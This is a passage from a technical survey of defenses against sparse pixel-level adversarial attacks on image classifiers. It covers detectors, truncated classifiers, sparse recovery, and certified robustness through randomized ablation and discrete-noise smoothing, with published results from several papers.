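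Xu and colleagues repeated the attack on their own MNIST network with a far stricter detection threshold, 0.0029 instead of 0.3076. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when any wrong class counted as success. Picking the cutoff for black and white at random reduced this to 17%, but an attack on three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%. When they also capped the change to each pixel value at 0.3, the original attack succeeded on 1%, but an L0 attacker faces no such cap. The detector also couldn't use such a strict threshold on CIFAR-10, where filtering disturbs clean predictions much more, and they didn't run the adaptive attack there.

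Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, came closer to a sparse test by using EAD, an attack that penalizes a mixture of L1 and L2 distance. They gave the attack no information about the detector and strengthened it only by requiring the wrong class to outscore the others by a larger margin. The table shows how often the attack beat the joint CIFAR-10 detector when any wrong class counted as a success.

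| Required margin | Success | Mean L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 6.4 |
| 30 | 78% | 18.9 |
| 50 | 94% | 42.4 |
| 70 | 100% | 83.1 |

The usual L1 budget of 12 falls between the first two rows. The distances are averages rather than limits, so the success rate at 12 is uncertain, but the detector would probably miss about half the attacks. This supports the view that it had mainly been catching fragile images.

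Pixel deflection did no better. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used BPDA to get around the pixel swaps and reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. They could also make the model predict a wrong class of their choice 97% of the time, where success required that class in at least nine of ten random runs. This attack was also dense, changing each value by up to 4/255.

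Of these adaptive tests, only the one by Zuo and colleagues kept the number of changed pixels small, at under 2% of the image. It succeeded on 7 of 100 images. This low rate is weak evidence of robustness, because the attack only checked whether each intermediate image still worked after inpainting, and restarted up to ten times if none did. It used no gradient through the inpainting and no loss term for the detector. Zuo and colleagues leave attacks with a modified loss to future work.

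A better test would run Sparse-RS or sPGD on the filter and network together at a fixed pixel budget, which none of these papers did. Patches would be a natural starting point because they did more damage to the sTRADES network than searches over individual pixels, and a single-colored 3 × 3 patch keeps its color at five of its nine pixels after a 3 × 3 median filter.

### Detectors trained on attacks, and detectors for batches

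Zuo and colleagues also built a detector. It feeds the original and the inpainted image through two identical small networks and learns to tell attacked pairs from clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it caught 98.4% of CW-L0 images and 99.5% of JSMA images, with false alarms on 2.0% of clean images. It did just as well when they reduced the number of brightness levels instead of inpainting, even though that step alone restored the right label on at most 57% of CW-L0 images and 27% of JSMA images. The detector had therefore probably learned to recognize traces of the attacks and didn't need the cleaning to undo them. A detector trained only on JSMA images still caught 99.4% of CW-L0 images, but the two attacks leave similar traces, since both produce scattered, extreme pixels.

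The detector in *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) checks images in batches rather than one at a time. It tests whether a batch of incoming images has the same distribution as a set of clean reference images. The test combines how widely the network's internal features spread across the batch with how they vary when random noise is added to each image. The detector then repeatedly shuffles the incoming and reference images together to estimate how large a difference arises by chance, and sets its threshold so that a clean batch triggers an alarm at most 5% of the time.

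Zhou and colleagues report near-perfect detection of batches attacked with sPGD and L1-APGD, but the attacker in those tests apparently didn't know about the detector. Their main adaptive test uses dense PGD, with a limit of 4/255, to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's statistic. This attack reduced detection from 100% to 81.8% for batches of ten, but detection was 99.8% for batches of twenty. With the spread measurement alone, detection for batches of ten fell from 100% to 18.6%. An equivalent attack under a pixel budget might do better or worse, since the attacker could change fewer pixels but change each one much more.

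A high detection rate on sPGD images is also weak evidence that a detector would catch adversarial images that sPGD fails to find. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows six ImageNet images that its new attack breaks with 50 pixels, although Sparse-RS and the projected version of sPGD both fail on them.

The larger limitation is that an alarm applies to the whole batch, so it doesn't identify which image to reject. These results are also for batches in which every image was attacked. When only 10 of 50 images came from a dense attack, the combined detector raised an alarm 35% of the time, and the spread measurement alone did so 78% of the time. A single altered road sign among 49 ordinary images would be even harder to detect.

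## Classifiers that discard extreme contributions

A classifier can limit how much any small group of input values affects its answer, without cleaning the input or identifying which values the attacker changed.

A linear classifier multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the products, and picks one of two classes by the sign of the total. Each product is that value's contribution, and a single extreme one can outweigh all the rest. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2021), in *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model*, replace the ordinary sum with a truncated one. They sort the contributions from largest to smallest, s₁ to s_d, drop k from each end and add the rest:

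$$\langle w,x\rangle_k=\sum_{i=k+1}^{d-k}s_i$$

In this theory, d is the number of input values and k is the number of them the attacker may change. Each value is a pixel in a grayscale image, or one color channel of a pixel in a color image.

The table shows seven contributions with k = 1. A positive total gives the right class.

| Attack | Sorted contributions | Ordinary sum | Truncated sum |
|---|---|---|---|
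| None | 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.3, −0.5 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 becomes −10 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.3, −0.5, −10 | −8.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 and 0.6 become −10 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, −0.3, −0.5, −10, −10 | −19.7 | −10.2 |

One corrupted value flips the ordinary sum but not the truncated one. Two corrupted values flip both, because truncation removes only one of them.

An attacker can still lower the score, most effectively by making the k largest contributions very negative. Truncation then drops those k, but it also drops the next k largest, which the attacker didn't change. The score becomes the sum of the d − 2k smallest original contributions, which is 0.3 in the example. If that sum is positive, no change to k values can alter the answer, so sorting the contributions once gives an exact certificate for a truncated linear classifier.

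An attack can therefore move the score by at most 2k times the largest original contribution. Delgosha and colleagues prove a looser bound of 8k times that contribution.

### A threshold near the square root of the dimension

Delgosha and colleagues analyze truncation in a Gaussian mixture with two equally likely classes. Each input is its class's mean, +μ or −μ, plus Gaussian noise. The defender knows the means and the noise levels. The attacker sees the input and its label, and can set k values to any number. The best classifier errs on 15.9% of inputs without an attack, but an attacker can defeat any linear classifier by changing one value without limit.

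Their classifier, FilTrun, has three steps:

1. Filter out a fixed set of coordinates, chosen in advance for the given budget.
2. Weight the remaining coordinates as the best classifier would if there were no attack.
3. Compute the truncated sum and return its sign.

Filtering helps when a few coordinates provide a large share of the evidence. The attacker can erase such a coordinate when it supports the right class and leave it alone when noise has turned it against that class, so using the coordinate does more harm than good on balance.

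In a simple case of the main result, all coordinates are independent and equally informative, so the total score is around 1 and each contribution is around 1/√d. An attacker who removes 2k contributions shifts the score by roughly 2k/√d, ignoring logarithmic factors. If k grows more slowly than √d, this shift vanishes as d grows, and the error returns to 15.9%.

If an attacker can change more than √d values, no classifier does better than guessing. Delgosha and colleagues prove this with an explicit attack. When a value favors the true class, the attacker keeps it with probability equal to its likelihood under the wrong class divided by its likelihood under the true class, and otherwise replaces it with a random number. The altered inputs then have the same distribution for both classes, so they carry no information about the label. The attack changes about 0.8√d values on average.

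The threshold isn't always sharp. In another of their examples, where a few coordinates are strong and progressively larger groups are weaker, the best possible error climbs gradually from 15.9% to 50% as the budget rises towards √d.

*Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2022) extends the √d threshold beyond Gaussian noise. Its classifier computes a log-likelihood ratio for each coordinate, which measures how strongly that value favors one class over the other, and sums the ratios after discarding the largest and smallest. The noise must still be independent and identically distributed, with a known, smooth density, and every coordinate must carry the same weak signal.

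These results hold in the limit of large d, and images aren't that large. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 channel values, √d is only about 55. In the equal-strength Gaussian model at that size, the truncated classifier's exact worst-case error is roughly a third for k = 5 and 50% for k = 10. The error bound in the 2021 paper is even weaker, at 81% for a single changed value, which is worse than guessing.

Natural images also violate the model's assumptions. Neighboring pixels are strongly correlated, and photographs of dogs aren't a single average image plus noise. Delgosha and colleagues give upper and lower bounds for correlated noise, but the bounds don't match, and the paper leaves closing the gap as an open problem. The box constraint helps the defender, since a real attacker can't set a pixel to −10. For these reasons, √d is a poor guide to how many changed pixels a real classifier can tolerate.

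### Learning the weights from examples

In practice the defender has training examples instead of a known distribution. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, ask whether adversarial training on n examples finds nearly the best truncated linear classifier. With probability at least 1 − δ, they show,

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat w_n,k)-\mathcal{L}(w^*,k)\;\le\; c\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}\,\log\frac{e\,n\,M}{d}}\;+\;5\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\,\log\frac{8}{\delta}},\qquad M=\binom{d}{2}+\binom{d}{2k}$$

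Here 𝓛 is the error under the worst attack, ŵₙ and w* are the trained and best possible weights, and c is an unspecified constant. Both terms on the right shrink to zero as n grows. The proof replaces the sign of one truncated sum with the signs of finitely many ordinary sums, to which standard results apply.

The bound holds for any distribution of inputs, including correlated ones, so it drops the least realistic assumption of the earlier papers. It applies to two-class problems where the truncation level equals the attacker's budget and training minimizes the number of errors under a perfect attack. If the classifier is linear and the changes can be of any size, sorting finds the perfect attack, but minimizing the number of errors is still hard.

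The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and it doesn't guarantee that the best truncated linear classifier performs well. Its bound is also informative only with a lot of data. With MNIST's 784 pixels and 60,000 training images, the first square root is about 1.1 at k = 10. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative there unless c is small.

### Truncation inside a neural network

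Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, put truncation into the first layer of a neural network. Each neuron in that layer drops its 10 largest and 10 smallest contributions. Adversarial training replaces filtering, because it can push the weights of vulnerable inputs towards zero. For the Gaussian model with independent coordinates, they prove that, in the limit of large d, truncation with the best weights tolerates nearly as large a budget as any classifier could.

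They tested a five-layer fully connected network on MNIST, and VGG-19, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. Truncation doesn't extend easily to convolutions, so they applied it just before VGG-19's first convolution, a choice they call heuristic. They trained against Sparse-RS with a budget of 10 pixels and 300 queries to the network, regenerating the attacked images every 25 epochs. The table gives the robust accuracy of four networks, all adversarially trained, under the same attack with 300 to 5,000 queries.

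| Network | Clean | k | 300 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 98.0% | 3, 5 or 8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 3 | 95.5% | 94.7% | 93.0% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 5 | 93.6% | 89.7% | 81.8% |
| MNIST, truncated | 98.7% | 8 | 85.9% | 73.2% | 58.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 87.7% | 3 | 64.5% | 52.7% | 39.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 87.7% | 8 | 52.9% | 40.2% | 26.4% |
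| CIFAR-10, truncated | 87.3% | 3 | 77.7% | 71.7% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 87.3% | 8 | 70.7% | 61.3% | 53.1% |

Truncation has almost no effect on clean accuracy and roughly doubles robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at k = 8 and 5,000 queries. On MNIST, neither truncation nor adversarial training was enough alone. Without adversarial training, the truncated network failed completely against attacks on 13 or more pixels, even when it dropped as many contributions from each end as the attacker could change. Truncation limits how far each first-layer neuron's output can shift, but nothing limits how later layers respond to many small shifts at once.

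The zeros for the ordinary MNIST network should be read with caution because Beliaev and colleagues let the attacker set a pixel up to 100 times beyond the normal input range. Image files don't allow such values, and a defender could prevent them by clipping. They also ran the Pointwise Attack, which adds salt-and-pepper noise until the network makes an error and then resets as many pixels as it can while keeping the image misclassified. The table gives the median number of pixels this attack needed.

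| Network | 100 times the normal range | Normal range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1 | 13 |
| MNIST, truncated | 17 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 2 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, truncated | 11 | 17 |

Within the normal range, the advantage on MNIST shrinks from 16 pixels to 8, while the CIFAR-10 advantage persists. But the Pointwise Attack is not a strong test. With the extended range, Sparse-RS fooled the truncated MNIST network on about 40% of images by changing 8 pixels, so the true median number of pixels needed in that range is probably well below 17.

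The same extended range underlies the claim in these papers that piecewise linear networks, which include most image classifiers, fail completely against L0 attacks. Under the box constraint, adversarial training alone gave a CIFAR-10 network about 60% robust accuracy against attacks changing up to 20 pixels.

The robust accuracies in the Sparse-RS table are probably also too high. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 queries lowered accuracy by 14 points for the truncated MNIST network at k = 8 and by 8 points for the truncated CIFAR-10 network, with no sign of leveling off. Beliaev and colleagues argue that a fair test would use about as many queries as the training attack, but a real attacker has no reason to stop at 300. They also tested with the attack they had trained on. For the sAT network, switching from its training attack to a different one halved the measured accuracy.

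Nobody appears to have run sPGD on a truncated network. Beliaev and colleagues published two years before sPGD existed, and neither of their attacks uses gradients. A gradient attack might work poorly because a neuron passes no gradient back to the contributions it drops, but that would not be evidence of robustness. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* circumvented k-Winners-Take-All, another defense based on sorting, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer and has discontinuities that hide useful gradients. A convincing test of truncation would combine sPGD with a much longer run of Sparse-RS, keeping perturbed pixels within the valid range.

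Truncation adds a modest amount of computation in principle. An epoch of VGG-19 training took 32 to 33 seconds with truncation and 13 to 14 without. For the MNIST network, truncation raised the time from half a second to about 30 seconds, which Beliaev and colleagues attribute mostly to unoptimized code. Generating the attacks took far longer, and fully training each truncated network took about five days.

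### Recovering an image from a few frequencies

Bafna and colleagues also treat changed pixels as outliers, but they estimate the original image instead of a robust score. They use the discrete cosine transform, the basis of JPEG compression, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. In a small image, a few of these patterns carry most of the content. The attacked image y is then

$$y=F^{-1}\hat x+e$$

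where F is the transform, x̂ has only s large coefficients, and e is nonzero at no more than k pixels. The defender knows s and k but not which pixels changed. Starting with both unknowns at zero, the algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, repeats two updates:

1. Subtract the current estimate of e from y, transform the result, and keep the s largest coefficients as the new estimate of x̂.
2. Subtract the image that the previous coefficients describe from y, and keep the k largest differences as the new estimate of e.

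Recovery can work because an image made of a few wave patterns spreads over many pixels, so it can't look like a few isolated spikes. The error in the recovered coefficients depends on how much of the original image lay outside its s largest coefficients, not on how extreme the attacker's colors were.

The guarantee requires the product of s and k to be small compared with the number of pixels n. Dhaliwal and Hambrook (2019), in *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise*, point out that the original theorem omits this condition, although its proof uses it. They also work out the constants. Their version of the guarantee holds when

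$$27\,c\,s\,k<n$$

where c is at least 1 and depends on the transform. Bafna and colleagues kept 40 coefficients on MNIST, where n is 784. Even with c = 1 and a single changed pixel, the left side is 1,080. The theorem therefore covers none of their MNIST attacks, which changed up to 55 pixels. Dhaliwal and Hambrook have a second bound that tolerates more changes, but its error grows with the size of the attacker's perturbation.

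The measured results were much better than the theorem would suggest. Bafna and colleagues trained their network on compressed images, which lowered clean accuracy by less than 1 point on MNIST and less than 2.5 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of clothing. They then attacked the network with JSMA and applied the recovery algorithm. Each cell gives accuracy before and after recovery.

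| Pixels changed | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.9% → 95.3% | 71.0% → 86.9% |
| 30 | 41.0% → 86.1% | 24.8% → 83.1% |
| 55 | 31.1% → 77.7% | 16.5% → 80.2% |

Against CW-L0, recovery raised Fashion-MNIST accuracy from 0% to 85.7%, though here the defense received the exact number of changed pixels for every image.

Larger photographs are less sparse in this basis. Bafna and colleagues suggest processing them block by block, but that fails if the attacker puts most of the changes into a few blocks. For a large adversarial patch on ImageNet, a case the theory doesn't cover, they used a different procedure that tries each possible patch position and picks the one that leaves the rest of the image sparsest. On 700 images, the patch cut accuracy from 76.4% to 12.0%, and the procedure raised it to 59.7%.

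None of these attacks took the recovery step into account. Bafna and colleagues thought it unclear how an attacker could do so, because they considered the algorithm non-differentiable, and they proposed random starting values as an extra precaution. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* found that every step was differentiable. With the recovery algorithm placed in front of the MNIST network and no other change, CW-L0 succeeded with a median of 14.8 changed pixels, compared with 15 in earlier work on an undefended network, so the defense gave no measurable protection. The paper also notes that changing 25 pixels can change how people read an MNIST digit, which makes accuracy above 75% at 55 pixels implausible for any defense.

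Dhaliwal and Hambrook also propose replacing iterative hard thresholding with convex optimization, and argue that this version appears non-trivial to reverse-engineer. Bafna and colleagues had expected the original algorithm to be non-trivial to reverse-engineer as well.

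## Randomized ablation and its L0 guarantee

Sorting the contributions gives an exact certificate for a truncated linear classifier, but not for a deep network. Randomized ablation can certify any network because it assumes nothing about the network's inner workings. The defender runs the network on thousands of copies of an image, each with all but a few random pixels removed, and takes the majority answer. If an attacker has changed only a few pixels, most copies contain none of them, so the network's answers on those copies stay the same.

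Levine and Feizi published the certificate in 2019. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran had already tried dropping random pixels as a defense, but without a guarantee.

### Turning one image into thousands of votes

The main setting is e, the number of pixels that each copy keeps. On MNIST, the best choice was 45 of the 784 pixels, less than 6% of the image. Classification takes four steps:

1. Choose e of the d pixel positions at random, with every set of e positions equally likely.
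2. Keep the pixels at those positions and mark all the others as absent.
3. Classify this copy with the base classifier, an ordinary network trained on such copies.
4. Repeat with 10,000 independent choices and return the class with the most votes.

Levine and Feizi double the number of channels so that an absent pixel cannot be confused with a black one. They store a gray value s as the pair (s, 1 − s), so white is (1, 0) and black is (0, 1). They store an absent pixel as (0, 0), a pair that no gray value has. Color images likewise get six channels instead of three.

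The encoding of absent pixels mattered little. When Levine and Feizi filled them with the dataset's average color instead, the median certified radius fell from 8 to 7 pixels on MNIST and stayed at 7 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell by about half a percentage point on each. Few real pixels have this average color, a gray, so the network could still distinguish missing pixels from real ones.

The base classifier trains on ablated images with the same e as at test time. On CIFAR-10 it overfitted badly. With e = 75, it classified 99.3% of ablated training images correctly but only 74.1% of ablated test images, even though training would hardly ever have repeated the same selection of pixels. A larger network narrowed the gap by about one percentage point. Voting corrected some of these errors, and the majority answer was right on 78.3% of test images.

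### Deriving the certificate

There are C(d, e) ways to choose e pixels out of d, and C(d − k, e) of them avoid all k pixels that an attacker changed. For each of those choices, the copy of the attacked image is identical to the copy of the original, so the base classifier gives the same answer. The attack can only affect votes on the remaining choices, whose share is

$$\Delta = 1-\frac{\binom{d-k}{e}}{\binom{d}{e}}$$

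Let p be the share of all possible choices for which the base classifier picks the winning class. After the attack, this share is still at least p − Δ. If it is above one half, no other class can overtake the winner. The defender can't compute p exactly, because there are far too many choices, but can estimate a lower confidence bound p̲ from random samples. The image is certified for k pixels if

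$$\underline{p}-\Delta>\tfrac12$$

For example, take MNIST with d = 784, e = 45 and k = 8. A random set of 45 pixels misses one particular pixel with probability 739/784, or about 94%. It misses eight particular pixels with probability

$$\frac{739\cdot 738\cdots 732}{784\cdot 783\cdots 777}\approx 0.62$$

so Δ is about 0.38, and the winning class needs about 88% of the votes. The colors that the attacker chose never enter the calculation, which makes the method a natural fit for the L0 threat model.

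Since p can't exceed 1, Δ must also be below one half. With e = 45, this limits the certificate to at most 11 changed pixels, even if the vote is unanimous. For other settings, the limit is roughly 0.69 × d/e.

### Choosing how many pixels to keep

Keeping fewer pixels makes each copy less likely to contain a changed pixel, but also harder to classify. The table gives Levine and Feizi's MNIST results for several values of e. The last column is the share of votes the winning class needs for a certificate at k = 8.

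| Pixels kept (e) | Clean accuracy | Median certified radius | Votes needed at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 59.8% |
| 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 68.8% |
| 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 76.9% |
| 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 87.8% |
| 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 97.3% |
| 100 | 98.8% | 4 | impossible |

If each copy keeps 10 pixels, an image needs only 59.8% of the votes to be certified against eight changed pixels, but the base classifier has too little information to reach that share on most images. If each copy keeps 100, the base classifier is usually right, but two thirds of the copies contain at least one of the changed pixels. The certified radius is largest when each copy keeps 40 or 45 pixels.

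CIFAR-10 has the same trade-off, with lower accuracy throughout. The median certified radius peaked at 7 pixels for both e = 50 and e = 75, with clean accuracy of 74.2% and 78.3% respectively. At e = 150, clean accuracy rose to 85.2% and the radius fell to 4. The same architecture without ablation reached 93.0%. Levine and Feizi suggest that each pixel of a small, complex photograph carries a lot of information, so removing most of them hurts accuracy.

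The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 20 pixels is nearly too large for randomized ablation to certify. At k = 20, Δ stays below one half only if each copy keeps at most 34 of the 1,024 pixels. If each copy keeps e = 25 pixels, the predicted class would need 89% of the votes to be certified, but the base classifier is right on only 58% of ablated test images. The certificate therefore can't directly confirm or refute the 61.7% robust accuracy measured for sTRADES at that budget.

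### Sampling, failure and abstention

The vote count from a random sample can overstate the true share p, so the certificate has to allow for this. Levine and Feizi use a two-stage procedure from earlier work on smoothing with Gaussian noise. They first draw 1,000 copies to identify the winning class, then 10,000 fresh copies to bound its share. Reusing the first sample would bias the estimate slightly upward, because the class was selected for doing well in that sample.

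The lower bound holds with 95% confidence. In the MNIST example, the winner needs about 8,840 of the 10,000 votes, although 8,782 would be enough if the sample were exact. With 1,000 votes, it would need nearly 90%. Drawing more samples brings the requirement closer to 87.8% but never below it.

Each certificate can therefore be wrong with a probability of up to 5%. Levine and Feizi repeated the MNIST and ImageNet runs at 99.9% confidence, using 100 samples to select the class and 100,000 to bound its share. The median radii didn't change, so the looser confidence level had little effect on the results. Later methods vote over a fixed partition of the pixels and have no such failure probability.

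Sampling also affects ordinary predictions. The certificate concerns the true majority over all C(d, e) choices, but a deployed system estimates that majority from a sample of votes and abstains if the top two classes are too close to tell apart with confidence. It abstained on 0.45% of clean MNIST images with e = 45 and 0.93% of CIFAR-10 images with e = 75. Levine and Feizi count abstentions as errors when they measure accuracy.

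An attacker can still cause abstentions within the certified radius. Suppose an attack on a certified image reduces the winning class's true vote share to 50.1%. The class keeps its majority, as the certificate guarantees, but 10,000 votes aren't enough to reliably distinguish 50.1% from 49.9%, so the classifier may abstain. A system that has to act on every image would need many more samples in such cases.

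### Results on ImageNet

Levine and Feizi tested 400 ImageNet images, each with 50,176 pixels. The table gives the median radius over all images and, separately, over the images that the method certified for the correct class. The ceiling is the largest radius that the formula permits.

| Pixels kept (e) | Clean accuracy | Median radius, all images | Median radius, correct images | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
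| 500 | 52.8% | 0 | 63 | 69 |
| 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 | 33 | 34 |
| 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 | 16 | 17 |

The best median certificate over all images was 16 pixels, with clean accuracy 15 points below that of the same architecture without ablation. The median is a poor summary here because, with accuracy barely above 50%, it depends on the images that the classifier only just gets right. With e = 500, the median was 0, but about a quarter of all test images had a certificate for at least 63 pixels, more than the smaller of the two common ImageNet budgets, 50 pixels.

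Half of the correctly classified images had certificates within one to six pixels of the ceiling, so the votes on them must have been nearly unanimous. A more accurate base classifier could not raise those certificates much unless each copy also kept fewer pixels, but it could bring more images above the 50% mark.

### Certified to 8 pixels, attacked with 31

On MNIST, the certificate covers changes to 8 pixels for the median image, while the attack that Levine and Feizi ran had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed. They used the Pointwise Attack, as did Beliaev and colleagues, with ten random restarts per image. In an earlier paper's tests, the same attack had to change a median of 9 pixels to fool an ordinary network and 22 to fool the best defense.

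Part of the gap arises because the certificate counts every copy containing a changed pixel as a vote against the correct class. In practice, the classifier will often still label a copy correctly when only one of its 45 pixels has changed. When 31 pixels in the image have changed, about 85% of the copies contain at least one of them, but the average copy contains fewer than two.

The rest of the gap may come from the attack's weakness. The Pointwise Attack probably also overstated the robustness of Beliaev and colleagues' truncated MNIST network, since Sparse-RS often fooled that network with far fewer pixels. Levine and Feizi chose an attack without gradients because the vote count has no useful derivative and because they could then compare their result with published figures. They mention a gradient method for attacking similar classifiers under L2, but adapting it to L0 would have been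 a substantial project. Each query took 10,000 passes through the network, so they tested only 275 images. A stronger attack would probably lower the figure of 31, though it is unclear by how much.

### The earlier certificate from discrete noise

A few months earlier, *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) had presented an L0 certificate based on a different kind of randomness. The method keeps each value of the image with probability α and otherwise replaces it with a different value chosen at random from the allowed range. As in ablation, a base classifier votes on many noisy copies, but here it isn't told which values are original.

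Almost any noisy copy could have come from either the original or the attacked image, so counting unaffected copies no longer works. Lee and colleagues instead consider every classifier that gives the winning class a share p on noisy copies of the original, and find the lowest share any of them gives that class on noisy copies of the attacked image. If that lowest share is above one half, the attack cannot change the real classifier's winning class.

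The worst classifier gives the winning class its votes on noisy copies that are much more likely to come from the original image than from the attacked one, because those votes contribute least after the attack. To construct it, the calculation sorts the copies into regions by the ratio of their probability under the original image to that under the attacked image, then assigns regions to the winning class in descending order until the share p is used up.

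Take black-and-white pixels with α = 0.8, and suppose the attacker flips one pixel. The other pixels have the same noise in both cases, so only the flipped one matters:

- A copy shows the original color at that pixel with probability 0.8 if it came from the original image, and 0.2 if it came from the attacked one.
- For the attacker's color the probabilities are reversed.

Suppose p is 0.9. The worst classifier puts 0.8 of this 0.9 in the first region, which the attack reduces to 0.2. It puts the remaining 0.1 in the second region, where the attack multiplies it by four, to 0.4. The total after the attack is 0.6, so the image is certified. With p = 0.85, the total would be 0.4 and the certificate would fail. The threshold is p = 0.875.

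Lee and colleagues certified a median radius of 4 pixels on MNIST, after rounding every pixel to black or white, and 1 on ImageNet, where the radius counts individual channel values. Levine and Feizi's radii of 8 on MNIST and 16 on ImageNet count whole pixels, with all their channels. Their MNIST attacker is also stronger because it can change a pixel to any shade of gray.

Levine and Feizi attribute the difference to how much information about the image each method preserves. They compare the two methods at settings where both need a 59.6% vote share to certify robustness to a change in one ImageNet channel value. At these settings, discrete noise leaves 10% of the values intact on average, and ablation keeps 9.6%. If all pixel values were independent and uniformly random, an ablated copy would carry about 116,000 bits of information about the original, and a noisy copy about 51,000. Real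 images are far from random, so the exact ratio means little, but classification is clearly easier when the input shows which pixels are genuine.

Lee and colleagues also measured how much their certificate underestimated robustness by trying every possible change of one or two pixels on black-and-white MNIST. For one-pixel changes, the certificate covered 92.1% of images, while 95.4% were actually robust. For two-pixel changes, it covered 77.4%, while 92.6% were robust. A certificate based only on the classifier's vote share can therefore miss many robust images, even when the calculation can't be improved.

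### A tighter bound and lists of labels

*Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) improved the ablation certificate and extended it to classifiers that return a short list of labels.

Their first improvement is theoretical. There are C(d, e) ways to choose the kept pixels, so every vote share is a whole-number multiple of 1/C(d, e). The defender can therefore round the winner's lower bound up to the next multiple and any rival's upper bound down. For real images, C(d, e) is so large that the rounding has a negligible effect, as Jia and colleagues note.

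The second improvement does help. Levine and Feizi's main certificate treats every vote that didn't go to the winner as a vote for one rival. Suppose the winner has 70% of the votes and the runner-up 10%, with the rest spread over other classes. The original condition needs Δ to be below 0.2. But an attack that changes a share Δ of the votes can at most take Δ from the winner and give it to the runner-up, so the winner stays ahead as long as

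$$\underline{p}_1-\overline{p}_2>2\Delta$$

where p̄₂ is an upper confidence bound on the runner-up's share. In the example, Δ can now be anything below 0.3. On ImageNet with e = 1,000, that raises the certified radius from 11 pixels to 17, ignoring sampling error. Levine and Feizi had also stated a condition of this kind, but warned that it needs bounds for all classes to hold at once, which makes each bound looser. Jia and colleagues use an estimation method that bounds all the classes simultaneously, and found the gain larger than the loss.

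A longer list is easier to protect, because the attacker has to push several rivals past the correct label and has to divide the changed votes among them. Write m for the length of the list. Jia and colleagues look at the m strongest rivals and, for each t from 1 to m, at the t weakest of these. If those t rivals have a combined share of at most Pₜ before the attack, they have at most Pₜ + Δ after it, so the weakest of them has at most a t-th of that. The correct label is certain to stay on the list if

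$$\underline{p}-\Delta>\min_{1\le t\le m}\frac{P_t+\Delta}{t}$$

For example, let the correct label have 40% of the votes and its three strongest rivals 20%, 15% and 10%. With Δ = 0.18, the correct label keeps at least 22%. The right-hand side is 0.28 for t = 1, 0.215 for t = 2 and 0.21 for t = 3, so the label stays in the top three. To guarantee first place, Δ would have to be below 0.1. With the ImageNet settings above, the top-three guarantee holds for up to 10 changed pixels and the first-place guarantee for up to 5.

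"Almost tight" in the paper's title means that no formula using only the bounds on the vote shares could add more than one pixel to the certified radius. For m = 1, such a formula could add none, because for any larger budget some base classifier fits those bounds and loses the label or ties. The actual network may withstand more changed pixels than these formulas can certify, but proving that would require more information about the network or a different kind of randomness.

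Jia and colleagues compared the methods on 500 images per dataset, with 100,000 samples per image and 99.9% confidence. Each ablated sample kept 50 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet. The table gives certified accuracy when the attacker may change one or five whole pixels. For the Gaussian rows, Jia and colleagues converted the L2 certificates from Gaussian noise into pixel counts.

| Method | CIFAR-10, k = 1 | CIFAR-10, k = 5 | ImageNet, k = 1 | ImageNet, k = 5 |
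|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 11.8% | 0.0% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| Discrete noise | 18.8% | 0.0% | 33.8% | 7.0% |
| Ablation, original estimates | 70.4% | 61.0% | 60.2% | 58.6% |
| Ablation, better estimates | 74.6% | 63.6% | 63.4% | 60.8% |
| Gaussian noise, top three | 24.4% | 0.4% | 32.6% | 9.0% |
| Ablation, top three | 88.6% | 78.0% | 74.0% | 69.2% |

Better estimates add two to four points, while ablation beats discrete noise by at least 26 points in every column. On ImageNet, certified accuracy hardly falls as the number of changed pixels rises from one to five, because five changed pixels affect only about a tenth of the votes when each copy keeps 1,000 of 50,176 pixels.

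### Sparse data beyond images

Discrete noise is poorly suited to some other kinds of data, such as networks of documents or people. A long list of zeros and ones can record which pairs are linked, and nearly all the entries are zeros. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, consider a citation network of 2,810 papers with about six links each. Flipping 1% of the entries at random adds about 28 false links per paper, so the false links far outnumber the real ones.

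Sparsity-aware smoothing flips zeros with a small probability and ones with a larger probability, so the noise can delete many real entries without adding many false entries. The certificate also has two radii, one for entries the attacker adds and one for entries the attacker deletes.

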